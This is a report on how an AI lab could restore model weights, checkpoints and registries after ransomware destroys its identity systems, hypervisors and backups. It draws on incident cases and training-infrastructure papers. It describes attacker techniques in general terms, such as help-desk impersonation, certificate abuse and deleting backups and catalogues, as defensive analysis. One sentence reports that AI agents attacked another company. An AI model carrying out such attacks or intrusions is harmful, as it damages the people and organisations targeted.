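# Recovering model weights and checkpoints after an attack on an AI lab

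## What an AI lab stores and what it needs to bring a model back

An AI lab trains large AI models, and most of what this work produces is a set of very large files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Ransomware groups, criminals who lock a company's data and demand money to unlock it, now often begin by destroying whatever the victim would use to restore its systems. The security company Mandiant calls this recovery denial. A lab attacked this way has to rebuild its models from the copies that survive.

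Bringing a model back takes more than an intact copy of its weights. Suppose most of a lab's systems are gone, and an engineer finds the undamaged weights of its main model on a storage server. To run the model, she needs the key that decrypts the files, a working login for the server, software that can load the files, and a working cluster of GPUs, the processors on which large models run. She also needs a record showing that this is the released version rather than one of several hundred related versions. To resume training where it left off, she needs another set of numbers about six times the size of the weights.

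### Weights and checkpoints

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step the model makes predictions on a batch of data, the training software works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradient), and an algorithm called the optimizer moves the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the move. GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but 16-bit numbers are too imprecise to record very small moves, so the software calculates with a 16-bit copy of the weights and applies the updates to a 32-bit master copy.

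The running averages and the high-precision copy make up the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state and a few small items. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpoint software of the Chinese company ByteDance, lists the small items as the position in the training data, the step number, the learning-rate schedule (which governs how far the weights move per step) and the state of the random number generator.

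A lab can serve users from the weights alone, but to resume an interrupted training run it also needs the optimizer state, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats as essential for a restart. Losing that state would be serious but not a total loss, because people routinely start new training from published weights with a fresh optimizer state. This is a different run, however, and it may not reach the same result.

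The sizes follow from simple multiplication. For a model of one trillion weights:

| What the lab stores | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit (enough to serve the model) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| One full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |
| 100 full checkpoints | | 1,400 TB, or 1.4 PB |

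The byte counts come from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, and *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses them. Other papers, such as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), give 16 bytes per weight because they count memory during training, when gradients take another 2. The software recomputes gradients at every step, so it has no reason to save them. The total of 14 bytes per weight matches a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which puts the checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights at 980 GB.

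A given lab's figure may well differ, since precision and optimizer vary. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that the optimizer's two averages can take up a total of 4 bytes per weight, or even 2, instead of 8. If the checkpoint keeps that precision, the trillion-weight model needs 10 TB or 8 TB. The number of checkpoints a lab keeps makes a bigger difference. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the open-source project LLM360 saved 360 checkpoints from a single run of a 65-billion-weight model. At 14 bytes per weight, they would take up about 330 TB, while serving the model takes 130 GB.

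### The archive and the checkpoint registry

The archive is the long-term store of weights and checkpoints, separate from the storage that training and serving use. Not every lab separates the two this clearly. ByteDance keeps new checkpoints on fast solid-state drives, where evaluation jobs usually fetch them soon after they appear, and later moves them to slower hard disks. It keeps all of them for traceability. The hard disks belong to the same file system as the solid-state drives, and the old file paths still work after the move, which is convenient for researchers.

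A lab needs a checkpoint registry, a database that records where each checkpoint is stored, how the lab made it and what it is approved for. Training one model can produce many checkpoints of the same size and format, which can be very hard to tell apart without such a record. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made its final pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last stretch of training. Meta then put the model through six rounds of further training on human preferences and curated examples, and at each stage it averaged models that it had trained on different data or with different settings. An engineer who restores the wrong checkpoint may put into service a model that never went through the last round of safety training.

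(Whether the file is also unaltered is a separate matter, for which labs can use signed manifests, signed lists of files and their cryptographic hashes.)

Each checkpoint also contains a smaller index. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds and saves one part of it, and a full checkpoint can run to thousands of files. ByteDance's software writes one global metadata file alongside them, which lists the file, starting byte and length for every piece of every block of numbers. If that file goes missing, all the numbers are still there, but someone has to work out where each of them belongs.

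ByteDance had to rearrange checkpoints for a different number or layout of GPUs more often to run evaluations than to train models. In six months it did so 19,844 times for evaluations, 13,080 times to pass a model from one training stage to the next, and 1,870 times to resume pre-training. Losing its registry would therefore stall a lab's evaluations as well as its training.

### What must be running before the model can run

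Running a model from its stored files depends on several services, most of them ordinary corporate computing. A secret is a password, token or key that a person or program uses to gain access. The identity system controls who may log in and what they may do; Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID are common examples. The key management system holds the keys that encrypt stored data, and often other secrets. A cluster orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, starts programs on a cluster's machines and restarts them when they fail. A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. Administrators manage all of this through a control plane, the administrative layer for servers, storage or cloud accounts.

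OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines how these parts fit together in the company's research environment, which runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with Entra ID as the identity system and Kubernetes as the orchestrator. Key management services hold credentials and other secrets. The storage that holds research weights accepts only requests that Azure has authenticated and authorised. A researcher who wants access needs approval from more than one person through an internal service called AccessManager, and the permission expires after a set period.

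In this arrangement, almost everything needed to run a model depends on the identity system. Kubernetes has to start the program that loads the model, and that program needs credentials to read the storage. If the credentials are in a key management service, the service releases them only to a recognised identity, which the identity system has to verify. Anyone who wants to repair part of this chain needs permission through AccessManager, and the approvers must be able to log in too. OpenAI also describes its infrastructure in code, so in principle it could rebuild a wrecked cluster from text files, but access to the systems that apply the code is restricted as well.

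In August 2026, after its own AI agents attacked another company, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from the environment and reduced standing privileges, the access rights that a person or program holds permanently. These changes limit how far an intruder can get with one stolen login. They probably also mean that fewer people hold rights they could use in an emergency, and that more depends on the service that grants temporary ones.

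OpenAI's outline doesn't mention hypervisors, because a cloud customer leaves them to the provider. A lab with its own data centre usually has to run them itself. Its identity servers, registry database and backup software may all be virtual machines on the same few hypervisors, even if the GPU servers use none. The hypervisors and the identity system can then depend on each other, because administrators log in to the hypervisors through an identity system that runs on them. Nobody notices this in normal operation, but if both are down, neither can be restored without an emergency login that somebody set up beforehand and that works without the identity system.

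OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that a thief who breaks into the storage can't use them. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it also means that engineers can't restore a model from a surviving copy unless they have access to the key.

### How a training run saves and reloads its work

Training runs save checkpoints because machines break. The GPUs work in lockstep, so one broken GPU may force the whole job to restart. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,000 GPUs. Over one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 47 were for maintenance or deliberate changes and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

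Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training and needed major intervention from staff only three times, with automation handling the rest. Its storage system held 240 PB on 7,500 servers. A full checkpoint of this model, at 14 bytes per weight, takes up about 5.7 TB. Meta therefore had ample room for spare copies, since the system could have held about 42,000 such checkpoints if it stored nothing else.

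In current systems, each GPU generally copies its piece of the state into its server's ordinary memory at set intervals. Training pauses only during the copying, if at all. While the next steps run, the server turns the piece into a file and sends it to a distributed file system, which spreads files over many storage servers. The software then confirms that every piece has arrived, because a checkpoint with a missing piece is useless.

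After a failure, the control software replaces the broken machine. Every server uses the global metadata file to work out which bytes it needs, then fetches them. The number of GPUs can differ from before. Wan and colleagues give an example in which six workers load eight saved files. The job then resumes from the saved position in the data, so it neither skips a batch nor trains on one twice. Any training done after the last checkpoint is lost, and the GPUs have to repeat it.

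How much work is lost depends on the interval between saves. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek typically saved every five minutes on its cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta saves each GPU's state to remote storage every 100 steps, which is a little over half an hour at about 20 seconds per step.

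Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that failures become more frequent as clusters grow, and that engineers have become very good at keeping training going despite them. In three months, ByteDance counted 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one, such as a job that hangs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company keeps spare machines ready and saves a checkpoint at every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. The software spreads the copies across failure domains, meaning groups of machines likely to fail together. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 per cent of its time in productive training.

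Salpekar and colleagues put Meta's failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. Their remedy divides the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model's state. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and it copies the current state directly from a healthy group. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised training time to 80 per cent. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports a similar recovery in about 40 seconds, but in tests with at most 512 GPUs.

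In all of this work, the copies that matter most from hour to hour have moved closer to the running job. Han and colleagues explain the reasoning most clearly. If a program crashes, it can reload quickly from a copy in the same server's memory. If the server dies, a copy survives in a neighbouring server's memory. Both servers are in the same rack to save network traffic, so a power cut to the rack wipes out both copies and leaves only remote storage. Han and colleagues accept the slower reload in that case because racks seldom fail. Once a complete checkpoint is safe in remote storage, their software deletes the older copies in memory to free the space.

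### Why these copies do not protect against an intruder

All these designs are meant for accidental failures. A broken GPU does not erase the spare copy in the next server, and a power cut in one rack does not affect the remote storage. But an intruder with the login of an administrator who manages both the servers and the remote storage can destroy the copies in both places. They can use the orchestrator to stop every job, which clears the copies in memory, and the storage control plane to delete the remote checkpoints. An intruder with permission to delete ByteDance's checkpoints could delete the older ones on slower disks as easily as the new ones, because the original paths still lead to them.

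An intruder who takes over the training job's credentials may be able to delete checkpoints without administrator access, because the job must be able to write to the remote storage and deleting old checkpoints is routine in many such systems. Keeping more copies under the same logins would not help much. The weights might survive an attack on storage in the memory of the lab's serving machines if nobody restarts them, and an engineer who thought of it in time could perhaps copy them out, but those machines would not hold the optimizer state.

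A restore is measured by its recovery point, which is how much recent work is lost, and its recovery time, which is how long the restore takes. DeepSeek's five-minute checkpoint interval gives a recovery point of five minutes for a hardware failure. The ten minutes Meta needed to restart 100,000 GPUs is a recovery time. Neither figure applies to an attack. If the newest copy the intruder could not reach is a week old, the recovery point is a week, no matter how often the training job saved checkpoints. The recovery time then includes rebuilding the identity system and everything that depends on it.

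Methods of keeping another copy also behave differently under attack. Suppose a training job finishes a checkpoint on Monday afternoon and somebody deletes it at noon on Tuesday.

Replication continuously updates a second copy to match the first. It protects a checkpoint if a disk fails, or if the building burns down and the second copy is elsewhere. But if the first copy is deleted, replication deletes the second a few seconds later.

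A snapshot records the state of a storage system at one moment, and the system normally keeps it alongside the live data. If an engineer accidentally deletes a checkpoint, a colleague can restore it within minutes from a snapshot taken before the deletion. However, an intruder with administrator rights over the storage can delete the snapshot as well.

A backup is a separate copy that the lab makes at intervals, keeps for some time and stores on another system. If the lab restores Monday night's backup, it recovers the checkpoint but loses whatever the job produced on Tuesday morning. The backup survives an intruder only if the other system has its own logins. Many organisations let administrators into the backup system with the same accounts they use everywhere else, which makes backups less of an improvement over snapshots than they appear. The lab also needs the backup catalogue, which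 records what the backup system holds, where it is stored and how to restore it.

Immutable storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting data until a set date. If the lab stored Monday's backup there with a lock until the end of the month, not even the backup administrator should be able to remove it on Tuesday. The strength of this protection depends on who controls the lock and the underlying hardware. The lock also preserves any data that was already corrupted when it was stored, which makes dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and its detection, important. If an intruder got in three weeks ago and altered a checkpoint then, every backup since may contain the altered version. And if the lab encrypted the backup and kept the only key in the key management system that the intruder wiped, the backup's 14 TB of data will be intact but unreadable.

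## Ransomware cases of 2025: loss of identity systems and hypervisors

Outsiders learn most of what they know about attacks on recovery systems from the firms that victims hire afterwards. Google's Mandiant is one of the largest of these firms, and its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Ransomware accounted for 13 per cent of those investigations.

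The cases come from Mandiant's own clients, so the sample is not representative. A company that restored its systems without outside help is unlikely to be in it. Mandiant has also removed anything that could identify the victims, so nobody can compare its account of a case with the victim's. The descriptions rarely include a count, so "several investigations" might mean three or thirty. The report is therefore good evidence that intruders have done certain things to real companies, but much weaker evidence of how often they do them.

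*Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ransomware cases that Google's investigators handled in 2025. It cites an outside estimate that the share of victims who restored from backup rose from 11 per cent in 2022 to about 28 per cent in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. Victims who can restore have less reason to pay, which gives attackers a reason to target the systems needed for recovery. Mandiant uses the term "recovery denial" for attacks on backups, identity systems and the hypervisor control plane. In a summary of the *M-Trends 2026* report that has the same title, Kutscher (2026) describes the victim's choice as "pay or rebuild".

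Mandiant goes further and claims that recovery denial has replaced data theft as the groups' primary objective. This is hard to reconcile with Sadayappan and colleagues' finding of confirmed or suspected data theft in 77 per cent of ransomware intrusions in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2024. The groups seem to be doing more of both. An AI lab would have to plan for attackers who steal its weights and destroy its ability to use them in the same attack.

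The next section deals with backups. Losing the identity system or the hypervisors can stop a restore even if every backup survives.

### Taking over the directory

In most of these cases, the identity system is Active Directory. It runs on servers called domain controllers, each of which holds a copy of the same database of accounts, groups and password hashes. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that lets the server check a login without storing the password itself. When somebody logs in, a domain controller checks the password and issues a ticket that lets them use the company's other servers for some hours. The controllers protect these tickets with their own secret key.

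Active Directory can also issue certificates, which a person or program can present instead of a password. Administrators set up templates that define who may request a certificate and for whom. In many of the ransomware cases of 2025, Mandiant found that intruders had exploited badly configured templates to create administrator accounts or to pose as existing administrators. The company's rules on regular password changes and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, did not apply to these accounts, so a company could follow its own security policy fully without affecting them.

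Some intruders copied the entire Active Directory database, which gave them the hash of every password in the domain. The investigators treat every login in such a domain as compromised.

In several cases the intruders went from the domain controllers to the company's credential vault, a store of passwords and keys, and took dozens of powerful credentials in a single session. They then set up automatic tasks that changed the passwords of privileged accounts, which locked the defenders out of their emergency accounts. A lab's emergency login therefore has to exist outside the directory.

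An intruder who controls the directory also controls ordinary machines. Companies use Active Directory to send settings to all their computers at once, and intruders used the same mechanism to start ransomware on thousands of them.

Mandiant reports that intruders frequently gain administrative control within hours, and that defenders often disconnect their own identity system to stop the spread. This stops the intruder but also interrupts much of the company's business. At a lab set up like OpenAI, it would also cut staff off from the stored weights and from the service that approves access to them.

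The report's own statistics do not support its claim that ransomware groups have "collapsed" dwell times. The median dwell time for ransomware was nine days in 2025, and the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell from 56.5 per cent in 2024 to 48.1 per cent. The claim about speed may well be right for the takeover itself, since an intruder can take control in hours and still spend a week exploring the network.

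### Why changing the passwords fails

Changing a stolen password is enough if the intruder has only that password, but not if they have copied the whole directory, because the copy includes the key that protects the tickets. With that key, they can forge a ticket for any account without knowing its password. Defenders have to replace the key twice, because Active Directory also keeps the previous one. Mandiant advises companies to practise replacing it.

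Certificates cause a similar problem. A certificate generally stays valid after its owner changes the password, until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the intruder has also copied the key the company uses to sign certificates, they can make new ones.

To deal with all of this item by item, defenders would have to be sure they had found every forged certificate, hidden account and altered permission, while working on servers the intruder had controlled. Restoring the directory from an old backup doesn't help much, because the backup contains the same keys unless somebody has changed them since.

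The alternative, which Mandiant calls a greenfield recovery, is to set up a new, empty directory on clean servers, with new keys and new administrators, and move the company's people, machines and programs over to it. Much of this work is manual, which stretches the recovery from days to weeks. During that time the staff may not be able to trust their email or chat, because these usually depend on the old directory and the intruder may be reading them.

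Restoring people's accounts is probably the smaller part of this work at an AI lab. Training jobs, evaluation jobs, the checkpoint registry and the serving machines also log in to other systems, each with its own accounts and permissions. Staff would have to recreate these before a restored model could run, and people recreating hundreds of permissions in a hurry are likely to make some too broad.

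A lab that uses only Entra ID has no domain controllers of its own. Microsoft keeps the database and the signing keys, so an intruder cannot copy them from the lab's servers. But this does not protect against an intruder who becomes an administrator of the lab's tenant, its own section of the service. Mandiant reports attacks in which intruders used a compromised tenant to take over the victim's Azure storage accounts and destroy the data in them.

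It is harder to establish how often companies lose their identity systems. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a survey, puts the share of ransomware attacks that hit the identity system at 87 per cent. Semperis' *Ransomware risk* (2025) put it at 83 per cent of successful attacks a year earlier. Semperis sells software for protecting and restoring Active Directory, so it has an interest in a high number. It also describes the same 87 per cent as both "targeted" and "compromised", although a failed attempt on a directory is far less serious than its loss. Perhaps the more useful result is that only half of the victims had a dedicated backup of their identity system.

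Another vendor's survey, Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026), covers 2,158 technology and security managers at organisations hit by ransomware. Its figure measures something different, how attacks began, and is far higher than what investigators found. Mandiant attributes 10 per cent of ransomware intrusions to stolen credentials and another 20 per cent to brute force, the repeated guessing of passwords. The two sources evidently count different things. None of these figures gives the share of attacks in which the victim had to build a new directory, the figure a lab would most want.

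### Maersk in 2017

The best-known public case of a company losing its directory is still Maersk, the Danish shipping company. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread around the world from Ukraine, where the attackers had hidden it in an update to a popular accounting program. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers could not decrypt the disks.

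Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) reconstructs what happened inside Maersk. The company had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another so that any of them could stand in for the rest, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped all of those that were online. Maersk's staff found backups of nearly all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but no backup of a domain controller.

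One domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya reached it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send several hundred gigabytes to the recovery centre in England, and nobody in the Ghanaian office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. The recovery team could then use this copy to rebuild the directory, followed by everything that depended on it.

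Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Greenberg reports that some staff kept rebuilding software for nearly two months. Maersk estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

People had mistaken replication across Maersk's 150 domain controllers for backup. The controllers would have withstood a fire in one building or in fifty. But Maersk's ten-day rebuild is probably too optimistic a forecast for an attack like those of 2025. NotPetya was built to destroy and spread by itself, so Maersk could rebuild from the old directory once it had found a copy. If a criminal group had spent a week inside the company and copied the database first, the group would also have had the keys on the hard drive from Ghana. The drive would still have been valuable as a record of who and what had been in the directory,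 but Maersk could not safely have kept using that copy unchanged.

### Encryption beneath the virtual machines

A hypervisor handles each virtual machine's disk as a large file. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy, delete or encrypt that file without logging in to the virtual machine. Companies often run dozens of virtual machines on each hypervisor, so an attack on one disables many servers at once.

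Many companies connect their hypervisors to Active Directory so that administrators need only one account. In some of these setups, every member of a certain directory group automatically becomes an administrator of every connected hypervisor. Mandiant found that intruders had added a hijacked service account, an account meant for a program, to this group. They could then switch off the hypervisors' firewalls and launch ransomware on dozens of hypervisors almost immediately, without breaking into each one separately.

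The ransomware shuts down the virtual machines, then encrypts their disk files. Companies normally install security software inside the virtual machines, where it can stop a program that starts encrypting files. This software has no effect on a program running on the hypervisor underneath, and hypervisors often use specialised operating systems that cannot run it.

In one Akira ransomware attack, the intruders encrypted most of the victim's virtual servers, along with the network logs. Investigators then had great difficulty working out whether the intruders had stolen any data. An AI lab in this position would not know whether anyone had copied its weights, and would have lost one way to tell whether anyone had altered a checkpoint.

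Intruders who control the directory can use it to take control of the hypervisors, and they also use hypervisors to read the directory. If a domain controller is a virtual machine, they can take a snapshot of its disk and read the Active Directory database from the copy. Security software on the domain controller would normally raise an alarm when somebody accesses the database, but it does not detect this.

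Sadayappan and colleagues report that intruders targeted virtualisation in about 43 per cent of the ransomware intrusions of 2025, up from 29 per cent in 2024. They note that their cases are only a sample of ransomware activity worldwide. Elsewhere in the article they give the share as "almost 20%" without explaining the difference. The lower figure appears in a passage about how attackers deploy ransomware, so it may count only the cases in which they ran it on the hypervisors, but this is a guess. CrowdStrike's *Hypervisor Jackpotting* (2023) had already described a growing number of attacks since 2020 with ransomware written for VMware's widely used ESXi hypervisor.

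### From a phone call to the hypervisor

Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a whole attack. It describes a group that Mandiant calls UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider and attacked retailers, airlines and insurers in mid-2025.

The group first calls the company's IT help desk, posing as an ordinary employee, and persuades it to reset that person's password. With this login, the group searches internal documents for the names of the administrators who run the virtual machines, and for the directory groups that give them their rights. It then calls the help desk again, posing as one of those administrators. Once it has the administrator's account, it takes over the server that manages the hypervisors, copies a domain controller's disk, sabotages the backups, and encrypts the virtual machines at the hypervisor level. The whole attack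 can take only hours.

Few of the steps in these attacks depend on software flaws. The attackers misuse legitimate functions, such as the help desk's ability to reset passwords and an administrator's ability to detach a disk. A lab that has spent heavily on finding software vulnerabilities might still be open to such an attack if a stranger can talk its help desk into resetting an administrator's password.

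The phone call may not be typical. Sadayappan and colleagues found no voice phishing, the use of phone calls to trick employees, in the ransomware incidents they analysed. About a third of those incidents began with a known or suspected software vulnerability, most often in the firewalls and remote-access systems at the edge of the network. The later steps seem more widespread, and Mandiant reports that other ransomware groups are adopting UNC3944's techniques for attacking hypervisors.

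The same account warns against "authentication loops", the circular dependency described earlier between hypervisors and an identity system that runs on them. If the backup software and the store of administrator passwords also run on those hypervisors, an attack that disables the hypervisors also takes away the company's means of restoring its servers. A lab's GPU servers may well run without a hypervisor (a later section considers whether they have an equivalent weak point), but they are of little use if the identity servers, the registry database and the orchestrator's management machines are all lost.

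### Slow restores and reinfection

Loss of the directory is one of three ways Mandiant has seen recoveries fail. Mandiant calls the other two velocity and re-compromise, and gives no count for any of the three.

Velocity is the pace of the restore. If intruders have encrypted the hypervisors and the local backups, the physical servers may still work but have nothing to run. If the intruders have also wiped the backup catalogue or the cloud copies, the company has to fall back on older archives that take longer to read. It then loses more of its recent work, which worsens the recovery point, and waits longer, which worsens the recovery time. A lab might find that the surviving copy of its checkpoint registry is a month older than the surviving checkpoints. It would then have a month's worth of very large files and no record of which had passed its safety evaluations.

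Re-compromise means that the recovery brings the intruder back. Companies rebuild machines from templates and use management tools to install software on them. If an intruder has hidden a backdoor in the template or in the tool's instructions, staff who follow the correct procedure will put the backdoor on every machine they rebuild, even after wiping the machines completely.

An altered software image may be a greater risk to AI labs than to most companies, because training clusters replace broken machines automatically and often. If an intruder changed the standard image for these machines, ordinary maintenance would gradually spread it through the cluster. Describing infrastructure in code, as OpenAI does, allows a quick rebuild, but only if the lab has a copy of the code it knows is clean. Code in a version-control system does have a history, and engineers can compare it line by line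 with a copy from before the attack, which is much harder with a server template that somebody has adjusted by hand for years.

### Keeping the hypervisors and the directory apart

Mandiant's main advice is to take hypervisors out of Active Directory and give their administrators separate accounts, either local or in a small identity system that serves only the infrastructure. Administrators should log in with a physical security key or something equally hard to phish, from dedicated computers, over a network that ordinary office machines cannot reach. An intruder who takes over the company directory then has no rights on the hypervisors and has to break into them separately.

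Kutscher's advice to route all of a company's software-as-a-service applications (programs it rents over the internet) through one central identity system addresses a different risk. A central system makes it easier to notice a stolen login and to shut out a former employee, which is useful for a few hundred everyday applications. But the systems a company needs to repair the central system cannot depend on it. At a lab, those systems would include the hypervisors, the archive, the key management system and at least one copy of the checkpoint registry.

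Mandiant also recommends encrypting the disks of domain controllers, so that an attacker who copies them from the hypervisor cannot read them. This is a good defence against theft of the Active Directory database, but it does nothing against ransomware, which can encrypt files that are already encrypted. To be able to restart the domain controllers after an attack, the company must also keep the disk keys somewhere other than on the same hypervisors.

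ESXi also has a setting that blocks any program that did not arrive in a proper installation package, which would stop most ransomware from running on it. Sadayappan and colleagues found that intruders commonly switched this setting off before launching their ransomware. They could do so because they had administrator access by that stage. Mandiant therefore advises companies to lock the setting with a security chip in the server, so that an administrator's login is not enough to change it.

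Companies should also send the hypervisors' logs to another system elsewhere so that they survive the encryption, and keep offline or immutable copies of the directory and other essential servers. They need an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of systems with its own logins, where they can check restored machines for backdoors before reconnecting them. Mandiant advises planning for the loss of both the main site and the main identity system, which is roughly what happened to Maersk.

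These measures make sense given how the attacks worked, but Mandiant recommends them more confidently than its evidence supports. It sells help with this kind of preparation, and it does not compare recovery times for clients with and without these measures. Somebody also has to maintain the separate accounts, remove people who leave, and test the logins regularly, because an emergency login that nobody has tried for two years may not work when it is needed.

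## Ransomware cases of 2025: destruction of backups and their catalogues

A company that loses its directory and its hypervisors can still rebuild if it has good backups, so intruders look for the backups before they encrypt anything. Mandiant found that intruders read the administrators' consoles and the company's documentation to learn where the backups are, how they are encrypted and how the backup database works. A lab's internal guide to restoring its models would be just as useful to them.

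A typical backup system has a server that logs in to the company's other systems on a schedule and copies their data. The copies go to separate storage, such as a disk system in the same building or an account with a cloud provider. A database holds the settings and the backup catalogue. Mandiant describes five cases in which intruders attacked part of such a system.

### Passwords on the backup server

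In one case, the intruders took over the victim's backup management servers and extracted encrypted passwords from the configuration database. They could decrypt these passwords. A backup server has to log in to other systems itself, often with nobody present, so hashes are not enough for it as they are for a domain controller. It needs the actual passwords and a way to decrypt them, which anyone with full control of the server can generally use too.

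The passwords gave the intruders administrator access to the company's storage controllers, the machines that manage its disk systems, and to its cloud accounts. They deleted dozens of backups of local systems and millions of backup objects in the cloud. (An object is roughly the cloud equivalent of a file, and one backup can consist of a great many, so the number of lost backups was probably far smaller.)

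This company had backups on its premises and in the cloud, which would have protected it against a fire, but the passwords for both were in one database.

An AI lab has the same problem if one program copies checkpoints from the training storage to the archive, because that program needs a login to both. If its archive login also allows deletion, the server that runs the program needs as much protection as the archive. Temporary cloud credentials are safer than stored passwords because they soon expire, but an intruder who controls the server can usually keep requesting new ones.

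### Accounts that connect backups to virtual machines

In two other cases, the intruders took over the service accounts that the backup software used to communicate with the virtualisation platform, and used them to destroy backups and other resources that the victims needed for a restore. Backup software uses such an account to copy a virtual machine's disk and to restore the machine. Mandiant does not say whether the intruders also destroyed running virtual machines, but an account that can overwrite a machine during a restore could probably do that.

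The accounts that backup software runs under are hard to protect with the usual methods. Multi-factor authentication is rarely an option because a program cannot confirm a login on a phone. Backup software also routinely deletes expired backups, so a mass deletion under its account may look like normal maintenance until somebody checks how much is missing. Accounts used by programs that clear old checkpoints from a lab's storage have the same weaknesses.

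### Copying the storage before encrypting it

Another victim kept important data on network-attached storage, disk systems that other computers use over the network. The intruders logged in to it remotely, switched on the local administrator account and changed the passwords. They installed tools, used them to copy the most valuable volumes, and then encrypted the originals, so the victim lost its local recovery point.

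Mandiant advises companies to use separate local accounts for hypervisors, but in this case a local account helped the intruders. Such an account protects a device only if intruders on the company network cannot reach the device's administration login, where they could enable the account or reset it.

Backup storage is also convenient to steal from, because it brings together data that the company otherwise keeps on many systems. In other investigations, Mandiant found that intruders had compressed the virtual disks of backup servers directly on the hypervisor and stolen them.

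At a lab, file size would limit how much an intruder could steal. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the weights of a trillion-parameter model (2 TB) takes less than half an hour, while copying 100 full checkpoints of the same model takes almost 13 days. An intruder would therefore probably copy the weights of the best model and encrypt or delete everything else. The lab might then receive a ransom demand from people who hold the only remaining copy of those weights.

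### Intact backups that nobody could restore

In the remaining case, the intruders deleted the backup configurations from the backup server, which cut the connection between the backup platform and the virtual machines it protected. The backups survived because they were on immutable storage, but the staff could no longer reach them through the backup software. They needed lengthy help from the software's vendor before they could start the recovery.

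The vendor's work may have taken so long because of how backup software commonly stores data, though Mandiant doesn't describe what the work involved. To save space, the software cuts each disk into blocks and stores identical blocks only once. The catalogue records which blocks belong to which disk on which date. Without it, nobody can readily reassemble the disks from the enormous number of blocks in storage. Some products store enough information beside the blocks to rebuild the catalogue, but the software may have to read the whole store to do so.

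The lock on the data worked as designed. The working catalogue cannot be locked in the same way because it changes with every backup, but dated copies of it can be. If rebuilding the catalogue takes longer than the time left on the data's lock, somebody has to extend the lock, or an intruder who still has access can delete the data.

Vendors of immutable storage tend to leave this problem out. Lagonsin (2026), in *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens*, reports on a survey that the research firm Omdia conducted for Object First, which sells such storage. In the survey, 93 per cent of technology leaders considered "absolute immutability" critical, meaning that nobody, including the most powerful administrator, can change or delete a backup. Only 16 per cent said they had it. Object First's chief executive calls such immutability the last line of defence. The company in Mandiant's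 case might have met even this definition, but it still could not restore anything without the vendor.

### Why losing a checkpoint registry would be similar

None of Mandiant's descriptions mentions a checkpoint registry, so the comparison with backup catalogues is based on how the two kinds of system work. Both hold the only convenient record of what the files in a very large collection are. A checkpoint registry records the checkpoints' names, order and lineage (the earlier checkpoints and data each one came from).

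Suppose a lab has 300 checkpoints of 3,000 files each in an archive that nobody can alter, and an intruder deletes the registry and its backups. All 900,000 files are still intact. If every checkpoint includes a global metadata file like ByteDance's, an engineer can work out which files belong together and how to load them. She can then use the saved step numbers to put the checkpoints of one run in order. The victim in Mandiant's case could not do as much without the vendor.

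An engineer without the catalogue would have much more trouble recovering information that the lab kept outside the checkpoint files than information stored in them. Two runs may both have a checkpoint at step 40,000, one of them from an abandoned experiment, so she couldn't tell them apart by step number. A model that the lab made by averaging several checkpoints may have no step number. To identify those checkpoints, she would have to guess which ones the lab used, average them again and compare the result with the file.

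A lab that loses its approval records cannot tell from the weights which checkpoint a committee approved for release and which it rejected. It could repeat the safety evaluations to learn how a checkpoint behaves now, but a good result would not prove that this is the version the lab released. Proving that requires a separate record, such as a signed manifest in a system that the intruder did not reach.

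The company in Mandiant's case could call a vendor that knew the software. A lab may well have written its own registry, which only a few employees would understand, and their notes may be on the systems the lab has just lost. Keeping only the checkpoints in immutable storage would not solve this problem.

### How often attackers reach the backups

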